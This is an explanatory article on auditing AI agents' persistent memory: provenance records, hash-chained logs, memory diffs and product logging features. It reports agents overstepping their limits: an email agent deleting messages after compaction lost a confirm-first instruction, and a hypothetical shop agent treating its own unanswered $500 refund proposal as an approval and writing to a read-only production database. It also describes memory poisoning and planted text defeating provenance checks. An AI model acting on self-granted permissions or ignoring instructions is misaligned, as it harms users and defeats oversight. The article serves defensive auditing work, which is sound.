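# Auditing the memory of AI agents: checking stored context against behaviour

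## What an audit of agent memory compares

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment system, and acts on the results. Many agents also keep records from one session to the next, including notes on past work, users' preferences, permissions and summaries of long conversations. An audit of agent memory later compares those records with the circumstances they describe and with what the agent did.

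Such audits matter because stored text can authorize an action long after anyone last checked it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with persistent state and explains how persistence changes the safety argument. If an agent forgets everything at the end of a task, an auditor can assess each task separately, and it is enough to check that the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorized. If the agent remembers, however, a cached credential may still open an account after the user meant it to expire, and a months-old summary may displace newer evidence because the search ranks it higher.

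In February 2026 an email agent deleted more than two hundred messages that its owner had only asked it to review. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, take the case from a press report and trace it to compaction, in which software replaces older parts of a conversation with a shorter summary. The summary left out the owner's instruction to confirm before acting. A log of tool calls would show the deletions but not the loss of that instruction.

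### From a conversation into memory and back

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the term *harness* for the ordinary code that runs between model calls. The harness assembles the prompt, parses and runs the model's tool calls, shortens the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes memory. The choice of harness changes results even when the model stays the same. Shah and Kathrotia cite measurements in which coding harnesses differed up to fortyfold in the tokens (units of text) they used per solved task. To learn why an agent did something, an auditor has to examine the harness as well as the model.

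The harness moves information among four places. The *working context* is the text the model receives in one call, including instructions, recalled memories, recent messages and tool results. The *session history* is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. The *memory store* holds the records, or *entries*, that remain after a session ends. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, databases, web pages or customers' accounts.

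For example, in March an engineer at an online shop tells an operations agent that the staging database, the copy the team uses to test changes, is at db-2 until the summer migration. The message enters the working context, and the harness also appends it to the session history. The model issues a call to save a note, and the harness writes an entry to the store: "Staging database: db-2." When the session ends, the working context disappears. In July someone asks the same agent to test a change. The harness fetches the entry and inserts it into the new prompt, and the model, which receives nothing else from the March conversation, issues a command to connect to db-2.

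Commercial products work much like this. With Anthropic's memory tool, the Claude model checks a directory of memory files before it starts a task and reads what it stored in earlier conversations. Claude requests each file operation, and the developer's application carries it out. This helps an auditor because code outside the model can log every read and write.

The agent left out the words "until the summer migration" when it wrote its note. Shah and Kathrotia classify such failures by what goes wrong when information moves from one place to another. The move can let in content that nobody checked, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. It can also rewrite content and lose part of it, as happened to the engineer's qualification. Or, when the harness rolls back a failed run, it can restore only part of the earlier state, for example by undoing the changes to files while keeping a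 note that the agent saved in the meantime.

An agent's prompt and its memory store are separate, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. In *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems*, an Internet-Draft (a working document, not a standard), Infantado and Leroux (2026) treat the context window as a temporary projection that software may truncate, reorder or discard. An auditor needs a copy of the prompt to see what the agent received, because a copy of the store shows only what it could have received.

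It also matters who wrote an entry. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), warns that storing conventions approved by a project's maintainers with things the agent inferred while working, without clearly distinguishing them, can give the inferences too much authority. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, separates the CLAUDE.md files, which people write, from the "auto memory", which Claude writes. At the start of every conversation, it loads the CLAUDE.md files and the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the auto memory. Notes beyond that limit remain in the store but are absent from the opening prompt.

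### Notation

A little notation keeps storage, retrieval and behaviour apart. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, write the store as a set of text entries,

$$M = \{m_1, m_2, \dots, m_n\}.$$

Given a request $q$, the agent retrieves a subset $R(q, M) \subseteq M$ and produces

$$y = f(q, R(q, M)),$$

where $f$ stands for the agent's way of generating outputs and $y$ for the output itself, whether an answer or a tool call.

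The formula helps locate a fault. If $M$ holds a false entry or lacks a true one, the fault began with what someone wrote, or failed to write, to the store. If the right entry is in $M$ but missing from $R(q, M)$, retrieval failed. If the entry is in $R(q, M)$ but $y$ contradicts it, the fault lies in $f$. For an agent that loads its whole memory file, $R(q, M)$ is $M$ up to the size limit.

It is a simplification because it omits the system instructions and tool results that also shape an output, and because a model that samples its output can return a different $y$ for the same input. An audit also needs a date because the store changes. $M_t$ is the store at time $t$, and the copy an auditor takes today may not be the one the agent used. Tan and colleagues note that logs do not always contain the retrieved set, in which case the auditor has to reconstruct it with the same retrieval mechanism.

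### Declared and operative context

Only part of an agent's memory store is relevant to whether an action was proper. The *declared operating context* is the set of statements in an agent's instructions and memory about whom it acts for, where it runs, what it may do and what someone has approved. This is a working definition, not an established term. It excludes many of the agent's notes, such as a user's formatting preferences, and includes text that may never pass through the memory store, such as a developer's system prompt.

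A declared rule may not be enforced, in which case compliance depends on the model. Anthropic's documentation describes both kinds of Claude Code memory as "context, not enforced configuration". Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of rule files in which 84 to 96 percent of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

*Operative Contexts*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, draws a related distinction between stored memory and the *operative context*, "the information that actually guides an agent's behavior". It uses this distinction to describe a failure called *silent contextual misalignment*, in which an agent acts on information that is out of date, uncertain, meant for another situation or otherwise unfit, and the user has no sign of it.

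An auditor can read the declared context in files and prompts but has to infer the operative context from behaviour. A declared rule may have no effect because retrieval missed it or the model did not apply it, and a tool result or a habit from training may change a decision even though nobody declared it. The definition in *Operative Contexts* covers only mismatches that stay hidden, so it leaves out some of what an auditor looks for. If a user sees a false permission in the agent's notes and leaves it there, for example, the misalignment is no longer silent, but the permission is still false.

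How much authority an entry deserves depends on what it is used for. AAIF's *Your agents memory is a software supply chain* argues that a memory good enough to help write an explanation is not necessarily good enough to authorize a change to a live system. Ding and colleagues treat authority, meaning whatever permits a stored item to influence an action, as a property to examine separately for each item. They coded 435 works for six properties, and authority was the rarest, appearing in 72.

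### A refund and a write to production

The online shop's operations agent makes a convenient test case. Suppose that its store contains three entries:

- **Entry A:** "Production is read-only." The operator wrote it. Production is the live system that serves customers.
- **Entry B:** "Refunds up to $500 are pre-approved." The agent wrote it. In an earlier session the agent had proposed such a limit, and the user never answered.
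- **Entry C:** "Staging database: db-2." The agent wrote it after the engineer's message in March, and the address is now out of date.

The *trace*, the time-ordered record of one run, shows that the agent issued a $400 refund and wrote to the production database.

Checking the trace against the store alone is not enough to judge either the refund or the write. That check would report the write and pass the refund, which falls under the stored $500 limit. But nobody approved the limit, so the refund lacks authority even though it agrees with the store. The agent proposed the limit, got no answer, and recorded it as a settled permission. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) describes a similar kind of unsupported entry, in which a memory writer can turn a plan into an accomplished fact.

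The write to production could have happened in several ways. Entry A may have been in the prompt, and the agent wrote to production anyway. Retrieval may have left entry A out. Or the team may have given the name db-2 to a production machine during the migration, so the agent followed entry C, intending to write to staging, and wrote to production instead. The list of actions is the same in all three cases, but if the cause was the wrong address, strengthening the wording of entry A would not fix it.

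Entry A is also ambiguous, because it can be read as a description of the system or as a rule. The description is false, because the database accepted the write, but the rule is still in force, because the operator set it and has not withdrawn it. An auditor has to decide which reading applies before calling the entry true or false.

### How declaration, fact and action come apart

The audit of this run compares what was written in the instructions and memory, what was true of the environment (including who had really approved what), and what the agent did. These can disagree in different ways.

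| Mismatch | What the agent's context or store declares | What is the case | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks a true rule | Entry A is in the prompt | The operator's rule is in force | Writes to production |
| It obeys a false statement | Entry C gives db-2 as staging | Staging has moved | Connects to db-2 |
| It acts on a stale permission | An approval that was once valid | The operator has withdrawn it | Does what the approval used to cover |
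| It acts on an unsupported permission | Entry B allows refunds up to $500 | Nobody approved the limit | Refunds $400 |
| It never receives the rule | Entry A is in the store but not in the prompt | The operator's rule is in force | Writes to production |

A memory system can keep returning a permission after it has been explicitly withdrawn. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested memory systems on pairs of policies, in which a revoked policy allowed a harmful action and the current one forbade it. Graphiti, which marks revoked records with validity dates, still returned them by default. Zep CE, which runs on the same engine, returned them with no status marker, so a program that queried it could not use status to tell the old policy from the new one.

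Unsupported permissions like entry B are what Cerruti and colleagues set out to measure. Their benchmark has one model maintain a memory of an organization's changing permissions and another model act on that memory without seeing the original history. In one case an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer up to $6,000 and later narrows the permission to lunches. A purchasing record with no authority to grant anything then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The memory-writing model absorbs the category, and an order for refreshments appears permitted. Writing $S$ for the true state of permissions and $a$ for the action, the authors describe the error as a pair of conditions:

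$$A(S, a) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad A_M(M, a) = 1.$$

The action is unauthorized in fact and authorized according to memory.

When the writing model updated structured records session by session, this happened for up to 45.4 percent of unauthorized requests. Once the false permission was in memory, the acting model used it in 99.0 percent of trials. The histories are synthetic and were partly generated by a language model, so the rates describe the benchmark and not the agents that companies run. The rates also depend heavily on how the memory was written. Unauthorized actions averaged 27.7 percent across the three test domains when the writing model updated structured records step by step, and 0.8 percent when it saw the whole history at once. The form of the failure still carries over to entry B. The acting model does exactly what its memory permits, and nothing looks wrong when it acts.

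*SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling failures in agent workflows, describes a case missing from the table. An agent may recall an accurate, up-to-date entry from a task with different goals or assumptions because the entry's wording resembles that of the current task. Even if the shop's operator had really approved refunds up to $500 for one product line, the agent could still wrongly apply that limit to another.

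Some false entries are deliberate. *Memory poisoning* means getting false or malicious content into an agent's memory so that it affects later behaviour. Tan and colleagues describe how an attacker can do this without direct access to the store, by using an ordinary conversation to lead the agent to write the harmful entry itself.

The wording of entry B does not show whether an attacker planted it or the agent misread silence as consent. To find out, an auditor needs to know which messages the entry came from, who or what wrote it, and when. Shah and Kathrotia therefore ask for the same records whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary error, such as a stale entry or a lost constraint. Records kept only after signs of an attack would not explain the email deletion of February 2026, which involved no attacker.

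### Five questions for the auditor

An auditor answers five questions about each action in the trace. The questions require different evidence, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another.

1. **What did the system record?** The auditor needs the store, the prompt and the trace from the time of the refund and the write. Without the prompt, nobody can tell whether entry A reached the model.
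2. **What changed?** Entry B did not exist before the session in which the agent made its proposal. A comparison of the store before and after that session would show it appear, and a similar comparison would show whether anyone edited entry A.
3. **Is the entry supported, and is it true?** Support concerns the entry's sources and truth concerns the world. The engineer did give db-2 as the staging address, so entry C has a source, and it is false today. Infantado and Leroux build the same caution into their data model, where the label "corroborated" means that supporting evidence or an authorized check exists and does not guarantee truth.
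4. **Did the entry cause the action?** Entry B's presence in the prompt does not prove that it prompted the refund. The agent might have issued the $400 anyway, because the customer complained or because a tool offered the option.
5. **Did the action comply?** The answer depends on the standard. Measured against the text of the store, the refund complies. Measured against what the operator and the user had actually approved, it does not.

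## Recording what enters and leaves memory

An auditor can compare an agent's memory with its behaviour only if the system kept records of both. Ordinary agent logs list model calls and tool calls but omit much of what happens to memory between them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks sequences of events against rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so a refund that a manager approved could look the same as one that nobody approved. With so little information, generic rules caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

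### Eight transfers

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record what goes in and what comes out each time it moves content from one place to another. They call each such movement a *state transfer* and distinguish eight.

Most of the record consists of hashes and labels. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that code computes from a text. Any change to the text gives a different hash, so the record can be used to verify an entry's exact wording without storing a copy. A *label* marks how much the system should trust a piece of content, or how sensitive it is. The *lineage* of a text is the set of earlier texts it came from.

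| Transfer | What moves | What the harness records | How it checks the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Tool output, files and web pages enter the prompt | Source, labels and hash of each piece; the tool call that produced it | Code carries the labels forward |
| Context assembly | Rule files, tool descriptions and recalled entries enter the prompt | Hash of each item; which rules have a matching control; which memories the harness admitted | Code compares hashes and applies a policy to the labels |
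| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older turns | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped; pointer to the full transcript, with its hash | Code matches identifiers; a model looks for the constraints |
| Memory write | Content from the prompt or the session history enters the store | Source pieces; authority label; result of any verification; the writer | Code checks the source; a model assigns the authority label |
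| Consolidation | The harness merges or rewrites entries | Source entries; authority label; validity; entries replaced or revoked | Code checks lineage and revocation; a model assigns the authority label |
| Action | A tool call changes the environment | Tool and arguments; lineage of the inputs; approval and number of times used; time | Code applies the access policy |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored snapshots; effects already committed | Code matches the identifiers |
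| Delegation | A task and some state pass to another agent | Task; lineage and labels; permissions passed on; result returned | Code checks that the sub-agent has no more permissions than its parent |

In the online shop, the context-assembly record would show whether entry A, "Production is read-only", reached the model before it wrote to the production database, and whether any code enforced the rule. The memory-write record for entry C would point to the engineer's message, where an auditor would find the words "until the summer migration" that the agent left out.

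Compaction can drop a user's constraint, and consolidation can give a remark more authority than its source had, so the records for both need to identify the original and the rewritten text. A rollback can restore a file but cannot recall a sent email, so its record lists the effects that had already occurred outside the system.

Counting how often an agent has used an approval helps auditors catch repeated actions, which can happen when the agent retries a step, hands it to another agent or resumes after a crash. If the shop's manager approves one refund of $400 and the agent pays it twice, both payments are linked to a genuine approval, and only the count shows that the second was unauthorised.

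Code can perform most of the checks in the table without calling a model, so they are fast and give the same answer every time. A check that calls a model is slower, and the text it examines may contain an instruction aimed at the model. Shah and Kathrotia therefore confine the model to a small part of the job. For compaction, the harness extracts the user's constraints before any untrusted content enters the prompt. After compaction, a model judges whether the summary kept each constraint, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if it did not. The harness saves the model's prompt and answer so an auditor can review them.

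An auditor can't tell from any of this whether a new memory is true. A coding agent can at least run a test before it saves a lesson, although code that passes its tests may still be insecure. Web and office tasks rarely have a test to run, and Shah and Kathrotia leave the truth check for these tasks as an open problem.

### One format for all eight

The eight records share a format with six groups of fields:

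1. the type of transfer, the step, the session, the time according to the harness, and the hash of the previous record;
2. who acted (harness, model, sub-agent or user), who is responsible, and what authorization was in force, including the approval's identifier and how often the agent has used it;
3. the identifiers, hashes and labels of the pieces that went in;
4. the identifiers, hashes and labels of the pieces that came out, with pointers to full transcripts in a separate store;
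5. the checks and their results, the user constraints and obligations in force at the time, and details particular to the transfer, such as which entries it revoked;
6. for actions and rollbacks, the identifiers of the snapshots of the environment, transcript and memory, tied to the cache and session on the model's server.

Because the output of one transfer is the input of another, groups 3 and 4 let an auditor work backwards from an action. Suppose an agent reads a long web page that contains a hidden instruction. The page triggers compaction, and the summary drops one of the user's constraints. The agent saves part of the page to memory. In a later session the harness recalls that entry, and the agent does something the user had forbidden. The auditor can trace the action's inputs back through context assembly and the memory write to the web page. The compaction record shows which constraint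 the summary dropped.

This works only while the old records exist, so Shah and Kathrotia require the harness to keep every conversation turn that contributed to a memory for as long as that memory lasts. Because this means keeping personal data for a long time, they propose storing identifiers as keyed hashes, which nobody can match to the originals without a secret key, and putting full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store.

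Harness code has to write the records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness also has to attach the source label. In the replay study, one line of planted text defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool result to the call the harness had issued prevented this.

Labels can also become useless by spreading too far. If a summary takes the lowest trust label of anything that went into it, one untrusted web page makes the summary of a whole conversation untrusted. A harness can avoid this by summarizing trusted and untrusted turns separately, tracking the source of each claim, or replacing old tool output with placeholders and leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

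### How a hash chain works

A log is weak evidence if someone can edit it unnoticed. Shah and Kathrotia link their records in a hash chain, an older technique for making such edits visible. Let $r_i$ be the $i$-th record, $d_i$ its contents and $H$ a hash function such as SHA-256. Each record also holds the hash of the record before it:

$$r_i = (d_i, p_i), \qquad p_i = H(r_{i-1}).$$

The harness writes $r_1$ with $p_1$ set to a fixed starting value. At each later transfer, it hashes the previous record and stores the result in the new one, so $r_2$ contains $p_2 = H(r_1)$. To verify the log, an auditor recomputes the hash of every record and compares it with the hash stored in the next record.

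Suppose record 57 describes the shop's $400 refund and someone changes the amount to $40. The hash of record 57 no longer matches the value stored in record 58. If the editor updates record 58 to match, its hash changes and the mismatch moves to record 59. Deleting a record from the middle of the log or swapping two records also breaks the chain.

No later record holds the hash of the last record, so an editor can change that record or delete the final ten, and the remaining chain will still verify. Anyone who can write to the whole log can also recompute every hash from record 57 onwards. To catch these edits, an auditor needs a copy of the latest hash stored where the editor cannot reach it, or a digital signature made with a key the editor does not have.

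Shah and Kathrotia describe two systems that add such protection to logs of agents' actions. The Agent Flight Recorder combines each batch of records into a tree of hashes and can publish the top hash, which covers the whole batch, on a public ledger. On synthetic workloads it detected edits, deletions, reordering and forks, where a log splits into two competing versions. AEGIS holds risky tool calls for human approval and writes each decision to a signed chain. Both systems concentrate on tool calls, and neither records compaction or consolidation, so they would protect the evidence of the refund better than the evidence of where entry B came from.

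The log must also be stored where the agent cannot write. An agent with a shell can alter any file its account can write to, whether because an attacker told it to or because it was tidying a directory. The session history is also unsuitable, because a rollback truncates it and would remove the evidence of the failed run. Shah and Kathrotia put the log and the active approvals in a separate store that belongs to the harness.

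Even a perfect chain shows only that nobody altered the records after the harness wrote them. It cannot reveal actions taken through channels the harness does not log, and an attacker may flood the harness with events until a buffer overflows. Shah and Kathrotia list both as open problems. They also assume an honest harness, an honest model server and an operator who cannot rewrite the store. The last assumption would be open to question in a dispute between a customer and the company that runs the agent.

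### Testing the records on injected faults

Public collections of failed agent runs omit what happens inside the harness, so Shah and Kathrotia created their own. They wrote a layer of Python code that logs all eight transfers and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Of these, 120 were harmless and included approved privileged actions, compactions, consolidations, delegations and clean rollbacks. The other 120 contained injected faults, 20 from each of six families:

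- an instruction hidden in an observation, with forged provenance text;
- a compaction that drops a user's constraint, in some runs behind a paraphrase;
- a consolidation that strips the limits on a memory's authority;
- an old approval that the agent uses again after a rollback;
- a rollback that leaves the model server's cache in place;
- a sub-agent that exceeds its permissions or mishandles untrusted content.

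They compared their records with two simpler logs. One contained only tool calls. The other followed the generative-AI format of OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common formats for monitoring software. The format's basic unit is the *span*, a timed record of one operation.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
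| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, code-only checks | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry-style log led to 42 false alarms in 120 harmless runs because it held no lasting record of approvals, so approved privileged actions looked like violations. The log of tool calls caused no false alarms but missed untrusted content that had passed through memory, approvals used twice, and caches that survived a rollback. Code-only checks on the transfer records missed ten faults, all constraints lost in paraphrasing. Adding model-based checks reduced the number missed to two.

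Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields to see how much the tracing depended on each. Without the lineage fields, they could trace 48.3 percent of faulty runs to the right step, down from 98.3 percent. The share was 65.0 percent without the authorization and cache fields, and 83.3 percent without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite.

The three losses are 60, 40 and 18 runs, which add up to 118, the number traced using the full records. This is the expected pattern if each injected fault leaves evidence in only one group of fields. The same researchers designed the faults, the record format and the checks, and the simpler logs lacked the fields needed to trace those faults, so the high score is partly a result of the design. The experiment shows that the checks work when the evidence is present, and that a log of tool calls cannot make up for a missing approval or source.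 It gives little idea of how many failures the records would catch in a company's own agents, where faults overlap and nobody knows in advance what to look for.

There were no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2.5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. For a company with 10,000 sessions a day, that would mean about 250 false alarms.

The six families also leave out ordinary facts that have gone out of date, such as entry C in the shop's store. A provenance check would let entry C through because its source is genuine.

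Overhead is less of an obstacle, at least for the code-only part. Over 20,000 calls, 2,500 for each type of transfer, the median delay was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight types. Compaction took 81.6 microseconds because the code has to compare identifiers across many turns. The average record was 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte. These figures exclude full transcripts, screenshots and any check that calls a model. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that nobody has measured the overhead of the model-based check for lost constraints, or how much it catches, on real failures. They also call for wider tests on live workloads and on agents that operate websites and desktop programs.

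### What Claude Managed Agents records

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, automatically keeps a history of memory changes. The agent sees a memory store as a directory of text files, which it reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, every change to a memory adds a version that records the change and who made it. An update that alters nothing adds no version, and only redaction can change an existing version.

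The "who" can be one of four things:

- a human user, for example someone working in Anthropic's web console;
- an API key, when a program calls the service directly;
- a service account, which identifies an automated workload;
- a session, when an agent made the change while it was running.

Entry B would fall under the last of these. Its version would name the session in which the agent wrote it, but not the user or API key that started the session. To find that user or key, the auditor has to look up the session separately. Anthropic also warns that the service records the identifier at the time of the change and never updates it, so it may refer to a user, key or session that no longer exists.

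Anthropic's announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, says developers can tell "which agent and session a memory came from". But a session may contain hundreds of messages, and for entry B an auditor also needs to know whether the $500 limit came from the user or from the agent's own proposal. The memory-write record that Shah and Kathrotia describe would point to the message the entry came from. With Claude's versions, the auditor has to read the session and judge which message that was.

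The service treats reads differently from writes. As Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains, reads appear in the session's event stream as ordinary tool events, for whichever tool accessed the directory. This is useful because the tool's result contains the text that the model received. But a single shell command can search or print many files, so an auditor who wants to find every session that read entry B has to go through each session's tool events and work out which files each command opened.

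As of June 2026, the guide also listed limits of 2,000 memories per store, 100 kB per memory and eight stores per session. When a store is full, attempts to create new memories fail, but existing ones can still be read and edited. If an entry is missing, the agent may have tried and failed to save it, and an auditor can look for that attempt in the session's tool events.

According to the same guide, the service kept versions for 30 days, but always kept the recent ones regardless of age. A memory that nobody edits may therefore keep its history for much longer, while one that the agent rewrites every day can lose its early wording within weeks. Anthropic advises developers who need a longer history to export the versions. Deleting a whole store also deletes its versions.

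Redaction is for leaked passwords, personal data and users' deletion requests. It clears a version's content, path, size and hash but keeps the record of who made the change and when. Without the hash, an auditor who kept an earlier export can no longer check that copy against Anthropic's record. Ordinary deletion adds a version with no content or hash, but the preceding version still has the size and hash of the deleted text for as long as the service retains that version.

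Stores are writable by default. The guide warns that if an agent handles untrusted input, a prompt injection could plant text that later sessions read as trusted memory. A developer can attach a store as read-only, and the file system then rejects any write. The shop's operator could keep entry A in a read-only store and let the agent write its own notes elsewhere. This would prevent the agent from changing the rule, though the agent could still ignore it.

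### A common format for memory events

A team whose agents use several memory systems would need a shared format for logging them, and OpenTelemetry is drafting one. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved its definitions for generative AI, which include memory operations, to a separate repository in June 2026. The project labels these definitions "Development" and had made no official release by 21 August, so field names may still change. The older list in OpenTelemetry's main registry, *Gen AI*, has a general operation for retrieval but none for writing to memory.

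Some products already use the new operations. Latitude's *Memory*, the documentation of a commercial monitoring service, lists five for individual memories (create, update, create-or-update, delete and search) and two for a whole store (create and delete). Each span can include the store and record identifiers, the number of records affected, the search query, and the records' text.

An auditor could use these fields to see that an agent created entry B on a certain day. Latitude's list has no field for the message behind an entry, its authority or anyone's approval of it, and the seven operations do not include compaction, rollback or delegation. Shah and Kathrotia find similar gaps in OpenTelemetry's generative-AI spans, which they say omit trust labels, the lineage of consolidated memories and the number of times an agent has used an approval. Ding and colleagues used a pilot evaluation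 to illustrate which memory-governance fields current wrappers do not expose.

Latitude records reads better than Claude's version history does. For each record, it lists every retrieval, with the search query that matched it and the user concerned. It also lists every change, with a comparison of the old and new text and a link to the session that made it. An auditor could open entry B and see which searches had returned it, and for which users.

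Latitude reconstructs the contents of memory from the spans that the developer's code sends, and does not need any history from the memory system itself. If a write produces no span, it never appears in Latitude's copy, which from then on differs from the real store. An auditor should therefore compare the copy with a direct export before relying on it.

Smaller mistakes in the logging code can also distort the history. Latitude treats each write as the whole record, so if the code sends only the sentence that changed, the history will show the rest of the entry as deleted. It treats a deletion without a record identifier as a wipe of the entire store, so leaving out that field can make a small deletion look like a total one. Because memory may contain sensitive data, Latitude's software leaves the text out unless the developer turns content capture on. Without the text, an auditor can see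 that entry B changed but not what it said before.

### The records behind the refund

For the shop's refund and its write to production, an auditor would need at least the following records.

| When | Transfer | What the record has to contain | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Observation | The engineer's message, its source and a pointer to the full text | The engineer gave db-2 as the address only until the summer migration |
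| March | Memory write | Entry C, with the engineer's message as its source and the agent as its writer | The agent left out the time limit |
| Earlier session | Memory write | Entry B, with the agent's own proposal as its source and no approval identifier | The limit of $500 began as a suggestion |
| Audited run | Context assembly | Hashes of all entries that the harness put in the prompt | Whether the model received entries A, B and C |
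| Audited run | Action | The refund tool, the amount of $400, the lineage of the inputs, the approval identifier if there was one, and the time | What authority the harness had on file for the payment |
| Audited run | Action | The database command, the name db-2, the machine that answered to that name, and the lineage of the inputs | Whether a command meant for staging reached production |

The first row uses the term "observation" loosely, since the text came from a person rather than a tool, but the harness can label a user's message in the same way. The last row includes the machine behind the name, which is not in Shah and Kathrotia's list of fields. Their action record includes the tool's arguments, but these would be "db-2" whether the name referred to a staging machine or a production one. The snapshot of the environment might show which machine it was, if it includes the table that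 matches names to machines.

An action's lineage lists only what was available to the model, so finding entry B there would not show whether it caused the refund.

The hardest thing to document is that the user never answered the agent's proposal. A missing answer leaves no log entry, so the auditor has to infer it from a complete record of the session. A hash chain guarantees only that nobody has altered the records the harness wrote, not that those records are complete. If the user could also have approved the limit by email or in a meeting, the agent's log isn't enough to rule out an approval. The shop can avoid the problem by requiring every approval to pass through the harness, which gives it an identifier and stores it outside the prompt. An empty approval field in the refund record then means that the agent had no authority to pay.

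## Comparing one state of memory with another

An auditor can compare copies of a memory store from before and after a session to list what the session changed. Programmers call this comparison a *diff*. The simplest diffs compare characters, while more elaborate ones are meant to detect whether a rewritten entry still means the same thing. A diff can show when a limit disappeared from the store and which session to examine, but it can't establish that an entry is true.

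### Four kinds of diff

A line-by-line diff suits memory stored in text files, such as Claude Code's notes. The program finds the longest series of lines that both versions share in the same order, and marks every other line as removed or added. It catches every edit, even a changed comma, and takes very little computation. But it gives every edit the same weight, so if an agent rewords its notes after each session, the auditor has to read through many harmless changes to find the one that matters.

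If each entry has an identifier, the auditor can compare the stores entry by entry. Let $I_s$ and $I_t$ be the sets of identifiers at an earlier time $s$ and a later time $t$, let $m_i^s$ be the text of entry $i$ at time $s$, and let $H$ be a hash function. Then

$$\text{added} = I_t \setminus I_s, \qquad \text{removed} = I_s \setminus I_t,$$

$$\text{changed} = \{\, i \in I_s \cap I_t : H(m_i^s) \neq H(m_i^t) \,\}.$$

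Reordering the entries no longer produces false differences, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of entries. The auditor still needs the text of the changed entries to see how they differ. The method also depends on stable identifiers. If consolidation merges five entries into a new one, the diff lists five removals and one addition, with no link between them unless the harness recorded which entries the new one came from.

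To compare meanings, an auditor can give a language model pairs of entries, one from each state, and ask how they are related. The old entry may *entail* the new one (if the old one is true, the new one must be too), contradict it, or do neither. This lets the auditor recognize harmless paraphrases and find contradictions between entries with different identifiers. It can also require many comparisons, since two copies of a store with 2,000 entries, the limit in Claude Managed Agents, form four million pairs. An auditor can reduce the number by comparing only entries whose hashes changed, but will miss a new entry that contradicts an old, unchanged one. The model can also mislabel a pair.

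A comparison over time separates the period when a fact was true from the period when the store contained it. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) mentions memory systems that track both. Suppose the online shop's staging database moved on 1 July, the agent connected to db-2 on 10 July, and an engineer corrected entry C on 20 July. A store with both sets of dates can give the address it held on 10 July, db-2, and the correct address for that day, which was different. If the store had kept only the date of the correction, db-2 would appear to have been right until 20 July.

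However, someone has to supply the dates. The agent left "until the summer migration" out of entry C, so the store had no end date to apply until the engineer intervened. The system must also keep superseded entries and use the dates when it retrieves them, which Graphiti did not do by default in the test of revoked policies. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which stores that only added entries did worse than no memory at all once earlier facts had reversed, while revoking the contradicted entries preserved accuracy.

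### A one-word change to the refund limit

Suppose entry B had an earlier version. The agent had proposed the $500 limit for warranty claims only, and its first note kept that condition. A later consolidation shortened the note:

```
- Warranty refunds up to $500 are pre-approved.
+ Refunds up to $500 are pre-approved.
```

Neither version has any support, because the user never answered the proposal. But the new version covers many more payments, including a $400 refund to a customer with no warranty claim.

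A line diff would show this edit, and a hash comparison would flag entry B as changed. A comparison of *embeddings* might let it through. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Software commonly compares two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

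A value near 1 means the texts are close. The two refund notes have the same subject and amount and differ by a single word, so their similarity is probably high. If the auditor's program flags only pairs below a threshold, it may skip this one. Raising the threshold would flag more harmless paraphrases, since a sentence can keep its meaning while most of its words change.

Entailment works better here because it has a direction. If all refunds up to $500 are pre-approved, then warranty refunds up to $500 are too, so the new note entails the old one, but not the reverse. An auditor therefore has to test both directions, and which result is dangerous depends on whether the entry permits or forbids something.

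| Old wording | New wording | Does old entail new? | Does new entail old? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty refunds up to $500 are pre-approved. | Refunds up to $500 are pre-approved. | No | Yes | Wider permission |
| Never write to production. | Never write to production during business hours. | Yes | No | Weaker prohibition |
| Refunds up to $500 are pre-approved. | Refunds of $500 or less have prior approval. | Yes | Yes | No change |

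### An instruction lost from an inbox task

Comparing a transcript with its summary is harder than comparing two versions of a note, because the summary is supposed to leave out most of the transcript. The email deletion of February 2026 shows that a summary can also leave out an instruction the agent still needs. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told the agent working on her inbox to wait for her approval. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source program, on her own computer.

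Yue later wrote that the size of her inbox triggered compaction, and that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. A small inbox may never fill the context window, so testing on one can miss this failure.

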